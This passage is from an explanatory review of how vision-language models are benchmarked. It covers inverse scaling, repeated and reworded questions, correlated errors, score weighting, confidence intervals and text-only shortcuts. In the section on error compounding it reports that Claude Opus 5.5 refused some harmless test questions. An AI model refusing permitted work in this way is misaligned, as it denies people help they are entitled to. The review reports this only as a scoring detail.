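The declines that Wang and colleagues call a "Scaling Law Paradox" are small. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so Qwen3-VL's 2.3-point drop after the 8B model could be chance. The 30B model is presumably the mixture-of-experts one, the only Qwen3-VL model of that size in Saxena and colleagues' list. The KidVis scores do show that open models gained little from size on these tasks. Models that are close to guessing may need to improve a lot before their scores start to rise.

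### Explanations with evidence

Bad labels explain only a small part of the flips. Three members of Saxena's team checked 127 questions that a smaller model had got right and a larger one had got wrong. They judged by majority vote that the larger model had made a real mistake on 84 percent of them, and that the other 16 percent were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. This confirms that most of these answers were wrong, but two equally good models would also make real mistakes on different questions.

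Models in one family can differ even when their vision encoders are of the same type and size, as they were in 271 of the 375 cases. Gemma 3's 12B and 27B models use exactly the same encoder, but the 12B model scored 95.1 percent on 41 questions about particle motion and the 27B model scored 51.2 percent.

Answering too quickly explains more. When Saxena and colleagues reran both models in every case with an instruction to think step by step, the median Net fell from 8 to 0. A quarter of the cases still had a Net of at least 5, and in slightly more than a quarter the larger model now led by at least 5 points. On average, the smaller models lost 3.9 points and the larger ones gained 5.2. Part of the change may be regression to the mean, because the researchers had selected cases with a high Net and did not rerun all of them without the new instruction.

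The effect of reasoning depended on the benchmark. Only 8 percent of the cases on MMMU's main test set remained with reasoning, compared with 42 percent on BLINK and 49 percent on MME, which asks yes-or-no questions about things like landmarks and celebrities. Reasoning seems to help more when the larger model has extracted the relevant details but not reasoned through them.

Apparent inverse scaling can also come from a missing basic skill. In *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026) tested models on diagrams that software engineers use to show how parts of a program relate. For example, an arrow from "Dog" to "Animal" means that a dog is a kind of animal. They reversed the arrows and asked the models about the relation shown. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

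| Size | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 39.1 | 21.7 |
| 4B | 1.7 | 32.2 |
| 8B | 15.0 | 76.1 |
| 38B (InternVL3.5) or 32B (Qwen3) | 18.8 | 80.3 |

When Cheng and colleagues replaced the names with meaningless letters, InternVL3.5's 2B, 4B and 8B models all scored below 50 percent, the score a model could get by always answering "true". These models could not read the arrows reliably even without a prior to influence them, so their scores on reversed arrows, which make the smallest model look the least reliant on its prior, are a poor measure of that reliance. Only the 38B model passed this check, and its low score on named diagrams fits a strong prior.

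With a third box in the diagram, the Qwen3 32B model's score fell to 32.2 percent, below the 2B model's 35.1 percent, although the 32B model had passed the check with letters. Cheng and colleagues don't establish why.

### Priors, distractors and "semantic interference"

The evidence is mixed on whether larger language models rely more on their priors, as they might, having learned more about how things usually look. Vo and colleagues found that Pixtral Large gave the usual answer to 72.3 percent of counting questions about altered images, compared with 59.0 percent for the smaller Pixtral 12B. Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite in most open families, where larger models were more accurate on altered images and gave the usual answer less often. Gemma 3 was the exception. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) found no reliable trend. Larger models responded strongly to the image on more questions,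 but the share of questions on which they followed their priors didn't fall by a corresponding amount.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that larger models may choose plausible-sounding wrong options more often, or that their extra training data may harm some skills. They tested neither idea. They also list regression in particular skills, but this mostly restates the pattern.

Wang and colleagues propose "semantic interference" as an explanation for the KidVis results. They suggest that a powerful language model reasons too much about simple visual tasks and produces plausible details that aren't in the picture. They did not test this by changing the language model or limiting its reasoning. The step-by-step experiment is some evidence against this explanation, because on average more reasoning helped larger models and hurt smaller ones.

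At least for small models, a controlled experiment also counts against the idea that a stronger language model makes a VLM worse at visual tasks. *Downscaling Intelligence* (Endo and Yeung-Levy, 2025) compared VLMs that had the same vision encoder and training data but language models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Performance on visual tasks fell most as the language model shrank. Going from 8B to 0.6B cut performance by 48 percent at locating objects and by 38 percent on one test of judging which pictures look alike, but made little difference on questions that depend mainly on knowledge.

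Endo and Yeung-Levy separated seeing from reasoning by having one model describe the relevant parts of an image and another answer from the description. Shrinking only the language model that wrote the descriptions lowered accuracy by 15 points on the kinds of task used in training and by 7 points on a separate benchmark. They suspect that each visual task needs its own way of extracting information and that a small model can learn fewer of these ways. Further training on captions, which makes the task more uniform, helped the two smallest models, as expected if they are right.

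The largest language model in the controlled comparison had 8 billion parameters. In seven of Saxena and colleagues' ten strongest cases, the larger model has at least 30 billion, and nobody has yet run the comparison at that size.

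## Small changes to the same question

A VLM that miscounts the mugs in a picture may be unable to count, or it may usually count well and have made a mistake on this one. A single answer can't distinguish the two, so researchers repeat the question and ask slightly altered versions of it. A model that can't count should keep failing, while one that can count but does so unreliably should often succeed.

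### Four questions, six attempts each

Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam* on this principle. It has 136 groups of four closely related questions, and each model answers all 544 questions six times. In one group, the pictures show words written in letters of different colours. In the original question, the model has to name the colour of the second letter in every word, and in the variants it has to do the same for the third letter, the vowels or the second consonant. Images appear in 79 groups and the other 57 are text only, so the overall scores only partly measure vision.

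Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and a variant only if at least one of seven models got it wrong. Models would therefore score higher on a typical sample of easy questions. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the selection did not target them directly.

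The people who checked the originals worked without a calculator or other tools. They were right 90.8 percent of the time on the originals that made it into the final test, but they did not answer the variants.

### How errors compound

Kelly and colleagues score each question by pass^4, the chance that four attempts are all correct, which they estimate from the model's six attempts. A question scores 1 if all six attempts are correct, 0.33 if five are, 0.07 if four are, and 0 otherwise. The score for a group is the product of its four questions' scores:

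family pass^4 = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where p₁ to p₄ are the pass^4 scores. ("Family" here means a group of questions and has nothing to do with model families.) The result estimates the chance of getting 16 attempts right out of 16, four at each question. It is a strict measure, since a model that gets 23 of its 24 attempts in a group right scores only 0.33.

Even rare errors add up over repeated attempts. If a hypothetical model is right 99 percent of the time on each of 16 independent attempts, it gets all 16 right about 85 percent of the time (0.99^16). To get all 16 right 99 percent of the time, it could make only about one error in 1,600 attempts.

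The table gives the percentages for the five best models, each at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Single attempt | At least one of four | All four | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |

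These models are right on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts, but they get every attempt right in 85.8 percent of groups on average. If errors were independent and equally likely on every attempt, that average would be about 60 percent. The actual average is higher because a model that gets a question wrong once tends to get it wrong again, which leaves more groups with no errors.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. It is almost as likely to answer a question correctly on all four attempts as on at least one, so its results are mixed on very few questions. Most of its errors come from about 2 percent of the questions, which it consistently gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on whole groups came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions with mixed results.

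Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability, because these models got at least one of 16 attempts right in almost every group. That test is easy to pass, since a model with a 25 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would pass it 99 percent of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite passed it for 98.8 percent of groups, although it was right on only 68.7 percent of single attempts. Consistent success on the other questions in a group is better evidence that a model has the skill.

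A few failures are refusals rather than a lack of ability. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer some of these harmless questions, and counting its refusals as correct would raise its group score from 63.0 to 67.4 percent.

### Perception errors and extra reasoning

About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Claude Fable 5.2, which assigned these causes, was also one of the models tested, but a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the share of perception errors at 72 percent. Questions with images make up 58 percent of the test, so the models got them wrong at least about twice as often as text questions.

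In about 40 percent of failures, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A model that counts seven keys as eight has some ability to count, but not enough for a test that requires the exact number.

Longer reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. The table gives the percentage of groups that four models got entirely right at their lowest and highest reasoning settings in this comparison.

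| Model | Mathematics and algorithms, low | Mathematics and algorithms, high | Vision, low | Vision, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 | 97.5 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5 | 93.3 | 62.1 | 47.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9 | 85.3 | 35.9 | 55.7 |

Gemini 4 Carbon gained 42 points on mathematics and algorithms but only 3 on vision, although it had plenty of room to improve on both. Across the 18 models, more reasoning added an average of 28.5 points on questions with strict rules about the answer's form and 1.9 points on counting objects. A model can recheck a written rule as it reasons, but if it has misread a picture, more reasoning may only repeat the mistake.

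Claude Sonnet 5.5 is an exception and gained about 20 points on vision. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's score fell by 14 points. Changes in a single model are less certain than the average change, because there are only 51 groups of vision questions and the 95 percent confidence interval on each of these two models' high scores is about plus or minus 13 points.

### Questions that people find hard

People and models had trouble with different questions. People were least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76 percent) and most accurate on vision (84 percent), while the models' accuracy ranged from 98 percent on mathematics and algorithms to 83 percent on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where 1 means the two orderings match and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The 95 percent interval is wide, from roughly −0.85 to −0.26,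 because there are only 19 categories.

The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions may partly explain this reversal. Every candidate had to be a question that a model got wrong, and a model that is good at text puzzles probably fails only on more laborious ones. People also make mistakes on such puzzles. For example, three of four people left out or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence. The human figures cover all 315 candidate originals and the model figures only the 136 that remained, but the five models from the selection stage showed the same order on the full set.

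Models also did no worse on the final original questions that people found harder. They scored 93 percent on those one person had missed and 89 percent on those all four people had solved.

People and models sometimes find the same kinds of question hard. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 tasks that ask about something a picture or video implies but does not show, such as whether a diver could see a particular fish. People scored 93.1 percent, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent. Of the four areas tested, 21 of the 25 models scored lowest on social situations. People also did worse on these questions (89.1 percent) than on questions about events in time (97.0 percent) or physical space (94.9 percent).

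### One failure and three successes

Kelly and colleagues found that the 12 best models seldom fail several related questions together. In 61 to 85 percent of the four-question groups where a model made any error, all its errors were on one question, and it got the other three right on all six attempts. This suggests that missing skills don't cause most failures, since a model that lacked a skill would usually fail the related questions too.

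The intraclass correlation measures how similar the results within a group are. It is 0 if failure on one question is no guide to the others, and 1 if the four questions always pass or fail together. For the 12 best models it was between 0.09 and 0.20. When each result is simply a pass or a fail, the chance of failing a second question after failing the first is

p + r(1 − p)

where p is the model's overall failure rate and r is the correlation. An invented model that fails 5 percent of all questions would therefore fail 14 to 24 percent of the relatives of a question it had failed. That is about three to five times its usual rate, so some weaknesses do extend across a group. But it would still pass at least three-quarters of the relatives.

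These figures come from strong models on questions they mostly get right. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got only 4.1 percent of the vision groups entirely right, and missing skills could explain a larger share of its failures than of theirs.

### Equivalent wordings and shifted pictures

The variants in *Humanity's First Exam* often have different answers from the original, and some may be harder than others, so equivalent wordings are a stricter test. In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) built TableTest, which includes 4,032 computer-generated pictures of two objects side by side on a table. The three open models they tested could name at least 96 percent of the objects when each object was shown alone.

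They then asked about left and right in eight ways. For comparison, they replaced each picture with two sentences describing which object was on which side. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two better models.

| Task | Llama 3.2, picture | Llama 3.2, text | Idefics2, picture | Idefics2, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a statement true or false | 86 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Choose a true statement from four | 86 | 93 | 84 | 95 |
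| Choose a false statement from four | 44 | 85 | 43 | 86 |
| Say whether A is left or right of B | 98 | 98 | 85 | 100 |
| The same, with "inside of" as a third option | 97 | 87 | 90 | 99 |
| Fill in both objects in "The _ is to the left of the _" | 26 | 96 | 39 | 88 |
| Name the object on one side of the table | 88 | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| Fill in "left" or "right" | 74 | 93 | 84 | 100 |

Llama 3.2 could almost always say whether one object was left or right of another, but when asked to fill in the two objects, it got both right only 26 percent of the time. It did well on the same fill-in task when given a text description instead of a picture, so the instructions alone were not too hard for it, and the problem arose when it had to apply them to a picture.

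However, the eight tasks require somewhat different skills. Choosing a false statement requires understanding negation, which models rarely learn from training captions. Two of the four statements were false, so choosing at random would score 50 percent, and both models scored lower.

Changing the word order within one task is a cleaner comparison. When object A was on the left, the three models averaged 89 percent on "Is A to the left of or to the right of B?" and 66 percent when the question mentioned right first. The models seemed to favour the direction mentioned first. But the effect did not appear when Khemlani and colleagues added "inside of" as a third option, so a simple tendency to choose the first option does not explain it.

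A model can succeed on some wordings of a question without having the ability being tested. The third model, InstructBLIP, filled in "left" or "right" correctly 92 percent of the time when the left-hand object came first in the sentence, but 12 percent of the time when the right-hand object came first. It was evidently answering "left" almost every time. A researcher who had tried only the first order would have concluded that it could judge direction very well.

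The three models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so these effects may differ in size in current systems. *PARC* (2025) tested 22 VLMs and found that they were more robust to rewording than to changes in a question's meaning.

Changing a picture without altering its content can also change a model's answer. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, moving whatever went past one edge to the opposite side. For 17 percent of the questions, at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer, and the figure for GPT-4o was 19 percent on a smaller set. They turned off random sampling, so ordinary variation between attempts is an unlikely cause.

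Each shift changed only about 6 percent of Qwen's answers. As with pass^k, the share of questions with at least one changed answer grows as researchers try more versions. If shifting an image by a few pixels changes a model's answer, that answer is poor evidence that the model has or lacks a skill.

### Different models, the same question

Different models often fail the same question in a group, which suggests that the failures aren't just random slips. In groups where at least three models failed, the question with the most failures accounted for 61 percent of the failed attempts on average. Kelly and colleagues calculate that it would account for 43 percent if each model's failures fell on a random question in the group. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three questions together.

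A model's errors therefore depend heavily on the particular question, and less on the skill it is meant to test. The rule that at least one model had to fail each question cannot fully explain the overlap, because it applied to all four questions in a group. The overlap may occur because the question is harder than it looks, or because the models share a design or training data that makes it hard for them. These explanations lead to different predictions.

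| Explanation | Who should fail the question | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden difficulty | People as well as models | A clearer picture or wording |
| Shared design | Models that process images in similar ways, but not people | Enlarging, cropping or shifting the picture |
| Shared data | Models trained on similar data, but not people | A more familiar subject, or training on more examples |

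Models did about equally well on the original questions and the variants overall, but one variant can still be much harder than other versions of the same question. This is hard to rule out because people answered only the originals. Objects that were partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over played a part in 16 percent of the cases where a model failed a question, and these cases were concentrated in 53 questions. Faulty answer keys seem to be a minor problem. When Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 audit the failures, it flagged only 3 percent of the wrong answers as possibly correct.

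Some evidence suggests that models overlook the same visual details even when their encoders differ. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that a question asked about and measured how much this changed six VLMs' next-token probabilities. The questions least affected by blurring tended to be the same across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.40 overall, 0.51 within the same family and 0.37 across different families.

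Closely related models thus agree somewhat more, as shared design or shared data would predict, but much of the agreement also appears among models that are not closely related. Zhang attributes it to similar pretraining. Hidden properties of the questions could also produce it, for instance if some can be answered from a rough impression of the scene. A weak response to blurring also does not always mean failure. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B made errors on 15 percent of the questions where blurring had the least effect and 25 percent of those where it had the most.

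Letting a model examine a picture more closely partly tests the design explanation. When Guo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, a program that lets it use tools over many steps, its score on 388 tasks rose from 30.8 to 51.3 percent. Many of its original failures therefore did not reflect fixed limits on its ability. But it also produced far more reasoning, so the gain does not all come from a closer look. Across the four combinations of model and program they tried, the number of mistakes that treated objects overlapping in a picture as aligned in real space hardly fell, from 102 to 101, probably because enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth.

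Shared data could give models the same priors as well as the same gaps. In 8 percent of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, so priors of this kind explain only a small part of the failures. For language models in general, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one large set of results. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often, which shared data and design could explain. More accurate models also agreed more often, and this may be because their remaining errors are concentrated on questions with an especially tempting wrong option, which is a form of hidden difficulty.

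Guo and colleagues examined whether models fail the same tasks and whether they do so for the same reasons. They used Claude Opus 5 to sort 8,573 failures by 24 models into categories such as misjudging size, missing a decisive clue or misreading the direction someone faces. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80 percent of those models failed for the same reason.

That figure probably overstates how similarly the models went wrong. Claude Opus 5 assigned each cause using the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the picture. One task asks whether two more books would fit on a shelf, and the correct answer is yes. Claude would probably label any model that answers no as misjudging size, whether the model misread the gap, overlooked the leaning books or guessed. It gave that label to 62 percent of all failures in the category that includes this task.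 Asking each model to mark the gap and the books before answering would show more directly whether the models made the same mistake.

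## What average scores hide and what to report instead

Benchmark developers usually summarize a model's results in one aggregate score. That score depends on the model's accuracy in each category and on how many questions the developers happened to write for that category.

### How weights shape the score

For a test with m categories,

aggregate score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ

where each a is the model's accuracy in a category and each w is that category's weight. The weights add up to 1. In a plain average over questions, a category's weight is its share of the questions.

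Suppose a test has ten categories. Three large ones hold 80 percent of the questions, and Model A scores 95 percent in each. Seven small ones hold the other 20 percent, and Model A scores 10 percent in each. Then

question average = 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 10 = 78 percent

category average = (3 × 95 + 7 × 10) / 10 = 35.5 percent

The category average gives each category a weight of 0.1. Both figures are correct, but neither shows that the model fails almost completely in seven of the ten categories.

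Now suppose Model B scores 85 percent in the large categories and 40 percent in the small ones. Its question average is 76 percent and its category average is 53.5 percent. Model A is therefore 2 points ahead on one average and 18 points behind on the other. If the three large categories have a combined weight of w, Model A's lead is

10w − 30(1 − w)

which is zero when w is 0.75. Model A comes out ahead only if the large categories carry more than 75 percent of the weight. New weights can reverse a ranking only when each model leads somewhere, because a model that leads in every category leads under any weights.

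The weight each task carries in an average can also differ between models on the same test. In *MultivationBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about motivation in stories, Phi-3.5-Vision could not process the picture versions of the long stories, so its overall score covers only the other tasks. *MultivationBench* recalculated the scores using only the tasks that all the models had completed, and the ranking did not change. Without that check, a model could score higher because it skipped questions it would have failed.

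### One score for 21 abilities

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight VLMs on 2,876 short-answer questions in seven categories, subdivided into 21 abilities. Two categories contain 70.9 percent of the questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that the two best models solved.

| Category | Share of questions | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 45.8 | 58.0 | 62.7 |
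| Shapes and charts | 25.1 | 82.5 | 73.1 |
| Recognising colours, actions and relations | 7.0 | 66.7 | 70.1 |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 6.3 | 83.4 | 61.9 |
| Orientation and mirror images | 6.0 | 65.1 | 64.5 |
| Grounding (counting and abstract concepts) | 5.7 | 31.7 | 31.1 |
| Tracking lines and contours | 4.1 | 66.9 | 57.6 |
| **Overall** | **100** | **65.6** | **63.9** |

GPT-6 Astra solved 27.5 percent of the counting questions, more than any other model. Counting makes up only 131 of the 2,876 questions, so it barely affects the overall score. GPT-6 Astra would have scored 64.4 percent overall if it had failed every counting question and 68.9 percent if it had solved them all.

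Qwen-3.8-Max reads text better than the top-ranked model and would overtake it if reading text made up more than about 61 percent of the test. But all eight models keep the same order whether the score averages questions, categories or abilities. In this case, the choice of weights affects the ranking less than it affects what a reader would guess about the models' ability to count. The ranking is also less reliable because Su and colleagues resized the pictures for Qwen-3.8-Max but not for GPT-6 Astra.

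Category scores are also averages. In the text-reading category, GPT-6 Astra solved 81.4 percent of the questions about layout and 45.3 percent of those about what the text said. Another category combines colour, actions and relations, but 156 of its 201 questions are about colour, so its score mostly reflects performance on those.

### Why these are not everyday error rates

Every question in HumanSightBench had to be clear, have a single correct answer, depend only on what the picture shows, be solvable by ordinary adults, and be unanswerable without the picture. To check that ordinary adults could solve it, three adults answered each question independently, with a limit of 60 seconds. They could zoom in but not crop or enhance the picture, and normally all three had to answer correctly.

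These checks make it less likely that a model failed because the question was unclear or the answer key was wrong. They don't show that the model misperceived the picture, since it could also have misread the task or reasoned badly. A few questions also look hard for people, such as one that requires counting the 106 rings that match a marked ring's colour.

Su and colleagues use pass@3, which counts a question as solved if any of three attempts is right. GPT-6 Astra's score of 65.6 percent could therefore mean an average accuracy per attempt anywhere from 21.9 percent, if it got each solved question right only once, to 65.6 percent, if it got each one right all three times.

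After the five checks, Su and colleagues removed questions that were too easy for models. Suppose a model correctly answers 950 of 1,000 everyday questions, and the developers remove 900 of the ones it got right. It then scores 50 percent on the remaining 100, although its accuracy on the original 1,000 was 95 percent.

Removing easy questions can also make an even profile look uneven. If the model has the same 95 percent accuracy in a second category of 1,000 questions, but the developers remove only 800 of the questions it answered correctly, it scores 75 percent on the remaining 200. Su and colleagues do not name the models they used for this screening or say how many questions it removed, so readers cannot calculate the original rates.

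Counting still stands out among the remaining questions. In an earlier round of tests, all eight models failed 61.8 percent of the counting questions on all three attempts, compared with 16.0 percent of all questions.

### Ten questions and three hundred

Qwen-3.8-Max solved 60 percent of the 10 questions about how things in a picture relate, and also 60 percent of the 300 questions about reading less common languages. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how differently a reader should treat the two scores. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is

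[ p + z²/(2n) ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured score, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. For p = 0.6,

10 questions: (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or 31.3 to 83.2 percent

300 questions: (0.606 ± 0.056) / 1.013, or 54.4 to 65.4 percent

With 10 questions, then, the score is compatible with a model that usually fails and with one that usually succeeds.

On the three abilities with 10 questions each, GPT-6 Astra scored 90, 80 and 60 percent. If its true score were 77 percent on all three, chance would produce a gap of 30 points or more between its highest and lowest scores about 37 percent of the time. With 300 questions per ability, a gap that large would almost never occur.

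The more familiar interval, two standard errors on either side of the score, is unreliable for small samples. For GPT-6 Astra's nine correct answers out of ten, it runs from 71 to 109 percent. For ten out of ten, it has zero width, which would wrongly imply that the model can never fail. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 72 to 100 percent.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran simulated tests with a known true accuracy to check how often confidence intervals contain it. With 100 questions, the standard 95 percent interval contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. They recommend using a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead, and treating each subtask separately even when the whole benchmark is large.

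Both intervals assume that the questions are independent. Five questions about one blurred photograph provide less information than five questions about five photographs, so an interval that ignores the grouping is too narrow. *MultivationBench* handles this by treating each whole story as the unit when it compares models. It also corrects for 28 comparisons using Holm's method, which requires the smallest p-value to fall below 0.05/28, the next below 0.05/27, and so on. A table with ten categories allows 45 pairwise comparisons per model, so it needs a similar correction.

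Chance also affects comparisons with people, who often answer only a sample of the questions. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), which asks models to find inconsistencies in scientific papers, gave people 40 questions drawn at random. Two models scored higher on those 40 than on the full set. Compared with 100 simulated draws of 40 questions, the sample was among the easiest quarter for both models. People still did better than the models, but a sample that happens to be easy for models could hide a smaller gap.

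### Questions that don't need the picture

A category score can also be high because the model doesn't need the picture to answer. *MMGist* (2026) gave models only the question text and sampled eight answers per question. The models were right 66.7 percent of the time on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2 percent on MMMU, a university-level benchmark. Some correct answers came from general knowledge, some from wording that gave the answer away, and some from lucky guesses among the options.

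Let A be a model's accuracy with pictures and T its accuracy without them. If it never loses a question it could have answered from the text alone, its accuracy on the remaining questions is

v = (A − T) / (1 − T)

A model that scores 75 percent with pictures and 51.2 percent without has a v of about 49 percent. Text-only answers can distort a profile. If v is 50 percent in two categories, but the text-only score T is 20 percent in one and 66.7 percent in the other, the same formula gives scores of 60 percent and 83 percent, although the model uses pictures equally well in both.

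*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared scores with and without pictures on each task. Removing the pictures lowered scores by up to 60 points on some tasks and barely changed them on others. Gemma 4 31B scored 100 percent without pictures on a multiple-choice counting task whose layout was fixed. But an unchanged score doesn't always mean a model has found a shortcut, since all three models scored zero on one task both with and without the pictures.

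*Watch Before You Answer* (2026) found that about half the questions in widely used video benchmarks can also be answered without the video. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 41.4 percent of the questions in VideoMME from text alone, although the benchmark's developers had reported less than 15 percent for the same model. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so the lower figure probably includes many refusals to answer, and a text-only score depends on whether the prompt makes the model guess.

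Testing a model without the pictures does not reveal patterns it could learn from other questions in the same benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) looked for these patterns by fine-tuning a language model, Qwen2-7B, on a benchmark's text without its pictures, then testing it on held-out questions. The model's score rose by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, both of which contain many template-based questions.

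On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 25.5 percent before the training, close to guessing, so a simple text-only test would not have revealed a problem. On MMMU, by contrast, training on the benchmark's text helped little, but GPT-4o could already answer 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions without pictures. General knowledge is therefore the likelier shortcut on MMMU.

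### Domains and consistency in scientific images

In *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) collected 161 questions about images that biotechnology scientists use at work, such as gels, cell counts and plasmid maps (diagrams of small rings of DNA). They gave ten models three attempts at each question, without tools. The table shows the average accuracy of three of the models, as percentages. The overall figure for Muse Spark 1.2 is calculated from its domain scores.

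| Domain | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Muse Spark 1.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary trees | 23 | 43.5 | 34.8 | 31.9 |
| Blots and gels | 23 | 30.4 | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Flow cytometry plots | 23 | 29.0 | 21.7 | 14.5 |
| Cell counting | 23 | 15.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 |
| Plasmid maps | 21 | 22.2 | 38.1 | 25.4 |
| Protein structure | 21 | 15.9 | 33.3 | 17.5 |
| Molecular structure | 20 | 31.7 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
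| Other | 7 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| **Overall** | **161** | **26.5** | **22.6** | **21.5** |

Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are about a point apart overall, but Muse Spark leads by about 16 points on protein structure and trails by about 16 on cell counting.

Each domain has only about 20 questions, so these gaps should be read cautiously. A Wilson interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's 43.5 percent on evolutionary trees runs from roughly 26 to 63 percent, though averaging three attempts could narrow it somewhat. Lau and colleagues report much narrower error bars for the overall scores, but they calculated them by resampling the three attempts at each question. Those bars show how much a score might change if the model took the same test again, but not how much it might change with different questions.

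In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave newer models the same 161 questions, along with tools for running code and inspecting the images. *VIALS-AA* (2026) counts a question as solved only if all three attempts are correct, a measure called pass^3. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 103 questions and GPT-6 Astra second with 101, a difference that chance could easily produce. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in only three of the eight domains.

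GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once in three attempts, but GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent every time and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 45 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results therefore varied between attempts on about 30 percent of the questions, and GPT-6 Astra's on about 12 percent. The two models have similar pass@3 scores, but a scientist who runs each model once could rely on GPT-6 Astra more.

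Access to tools can change a model's ranking as much as new weights can. In Lau and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5 percent without tools and Claude Opus 5 scored 24.4 percent. When both could use the same program to crop, enlarge and measure the images, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.4 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 65.8 percent.

### The case for one number

People who follow progress over several years need a common scale, because each benchmark stops being useful once most models score near the top. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index by estimating how a model's general capability relates to its expected score on each one. This lets people compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. On this index, for example, GPT-4 ranked first for about a year after March 2023, while no later model has stayed first for much more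 than three months.

A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found that they do, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 across at least 15 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, which raises every correlation. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks might agree less about the ranking if they covered only recent models, which would matter to someone choosing between two current ones.

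Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for a common factor behind the correlations between benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight.

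The next sum was barely distinguishable from noise. It separated models good at operating software and completing long tasks from models good at vision and mathematics, with Anthropic's Claude models at one end and several OpenAI models at the other. Vision is therefore one of the areas where a general score is most likely to mislead.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a similar finding that psychologists have debated for a century. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies the same method to 39 language models and 14 benchmarks, and points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has.

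A common factor does not prove that models have one underlying ability. Epoch AI describes two explanations that would each produce strong correlations between scores: a "deep" one, in which a single ability drives all the scores, and a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Differences between developers slightly favour the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

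Even if category scores were perfectly correlated across models, each model's profile could still be very uneven. In HumanSightBench, the eight models rank almost the same on counting as they do overall (rank correlation 0.98), but every model scored 19 to 41 points lower on counting than overall. The overall score is therefore a good guide to which models count better, but a very poor guide to how well they count.

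### Alternatives and their costs

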